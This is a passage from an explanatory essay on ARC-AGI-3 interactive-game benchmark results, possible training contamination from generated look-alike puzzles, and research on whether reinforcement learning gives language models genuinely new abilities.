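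Retaining a model's reasoning is also different from giving it a strategy for particular games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but the score stayed at 0% on a further game. The ARC Prize Foundation concludes that such harnesses do not reliably carry over to unseen games. The overfitting here comes from the people who design the harness, not from the model's weights.

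By November 2026 several models had reached the top of the scale. ARC Prize's *Results* also includes models that did well on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the two earlier benchmarks in the series, but poorly on the interactive games. The earlier benchmarks consist of static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
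| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |

The top scores are comparable with Astra's 62.7% only if they come from the Standard harness. The lower half of the table shows that skill at static puzzles does not guarantee skill at unfamiliar games. Inkling 2 Small solved 96.5% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but scored under 3% on the games. A player has to decide what to try and work out what the goal is, while a puzzle solver receives all the relevant information at the start.

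ARC-AGI-3 can no longer measure differences among the best models. ARC Prize also notes that the benchmark's games are deterministic, with fixed rules and clear endings, so success in them does not show that an agent could handle open-ended situations in the real world.

### How new the games were

In Procgen, an experimenter knows which levels an agent trained on, but companies seldom disclose what their language models trained on, so outsiders cannot check how similar the training data were to a test. Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but the developer can still generate thousands of similar games and train the model on them. If those games span the same range of variation as the secret ones, the test measures interpolation, even though no test game occurs in the training data.

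The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. A developer could use a model to generate new puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the successful reasoning, repeating the process millions of times. As evidence, the foundation cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 matched numbers to colours in its reasoning exactly as the ARC puzzles do, although the prompt had mentioned neither the puzzles nor the colours. This suggests that the training data contained a good deal of ARC material, but the test did not measure how much of the model's score came from it.

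For this reason, the foundation made the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones, but anyone could study the format after the release. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after that point and has not explained the jump to 30%. Anthropic might have trained the model on similar puzzles with rewards for exploring and discovering rules, though there is no proof of this. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. If Opus 5 had improved at unfamiliar games in general, it should also have led on Witness, so part of its lead on ARC-AGI-3 may be specific to that benchmark.

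### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Developers usually train a pretrained language model further, by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and a program or another model rewards the good ones. Several results from 2025 suggest that reinforcement learning generalises better. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained models on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the changed rule, while fine-tuning on example solutions made it worse. The models did need some fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, to learn the format of the answers.

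*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar finding by Huan and colleagues. They found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved a model in many other subjects, while supervised fine-tuning on mathematics carried over much less.

Reinforcement learning can generalise better than fine-tuning without enabling a model to solve any new problems. Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. In 256 attempts, it has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 80%, the model becomes much more useful, but it could already find the solution. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems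 than the original pretrained models when given one attempt per problem, but fewer when given many. Training had made good solutions more likely and narrowed the range of solutions that the models tried.

The way these algorithms learn gives some reason to expect this. Zeng and colleagues had their model answer each question 16 times and used an algorithm that favours answers with above-average rewards. If all 16 answers are equally wrong, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 16. Zeng and colleagues also removed many such questions in advance by having an existing model try each science question eight times and dropping the ones it always or never solved. In the terms used for curricula, these questions had an estimated learnability of zero.

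They also observed that their models rarely began to reason step by step when trained only on open-ended requests such as writing and conversation. Reasoning carried over to those requests only when training included mathematics and science. One explanation they cite is that reasoning behaviour depends on the pretraining data, where most worked reasoning is in technical subjects. If so, the limits of pretraining also restrict what reinforcement learning can easily bring out.

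However, small improvements can accumulate. Once a model has learned easier problems, it may occasionally solve one that it couldn't solve before, just as Avalon's agents learned to climb only after starting on easy worlds. Measuring the pretrained model's abilities does not show how far such a curriculum would take it. The curriculum would need tasks of many difficulties, which a model that generates environments could provide.

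The SIMA Team tried this on a small scale with Genie 3, a world model that creates photorealistic places from a description. SIMA 2 practised in generated city scenes, with Gemini scoring its attempts, and the team then tested it in generated natural landscapes. Its scores rose on nearly all the training tasks and most of the test tasks, so practice in the city scenes carried over to the landscapes. But most tasks involved finding and reaching things, which SIMA 2 could already do to some extent, so practice may only have sharpened existing skills.

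In its 2026 paper, the ARC Prize Foundation argues that models trained to reason can automate a field only if the pretrained model knows enough about it and a program can check their answers exactly. We cannot tell whether Astra's success five months later is a counterexample, because we do not know what it was trained on. The games require almost no specialised knowledge and came without instructions, which seems to count against the foundation's claim. But a program can check whether a player has won, so both conditions would hold if OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games.

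Published results rarely isolate the contribution of reinforcement learning. SIMA 2's designers compared the agent before and after reinforcement learning on coding, mathematics and science, but in unfamiliar games they compared only SIMA 1 with the finished SIMA 2. To measure the contribution directly, a developer could train copies of one pretrained model in the same environments, some by imitation and others by reinforcement learning. The developer would then test the copies and the original model with the same harness on games created after their training had ended, measuring success both in one attempt and over many. If the copies trained by reinforcement learning won games that the original never won in hundreds of attempts, that would be good evidence of a new ability.
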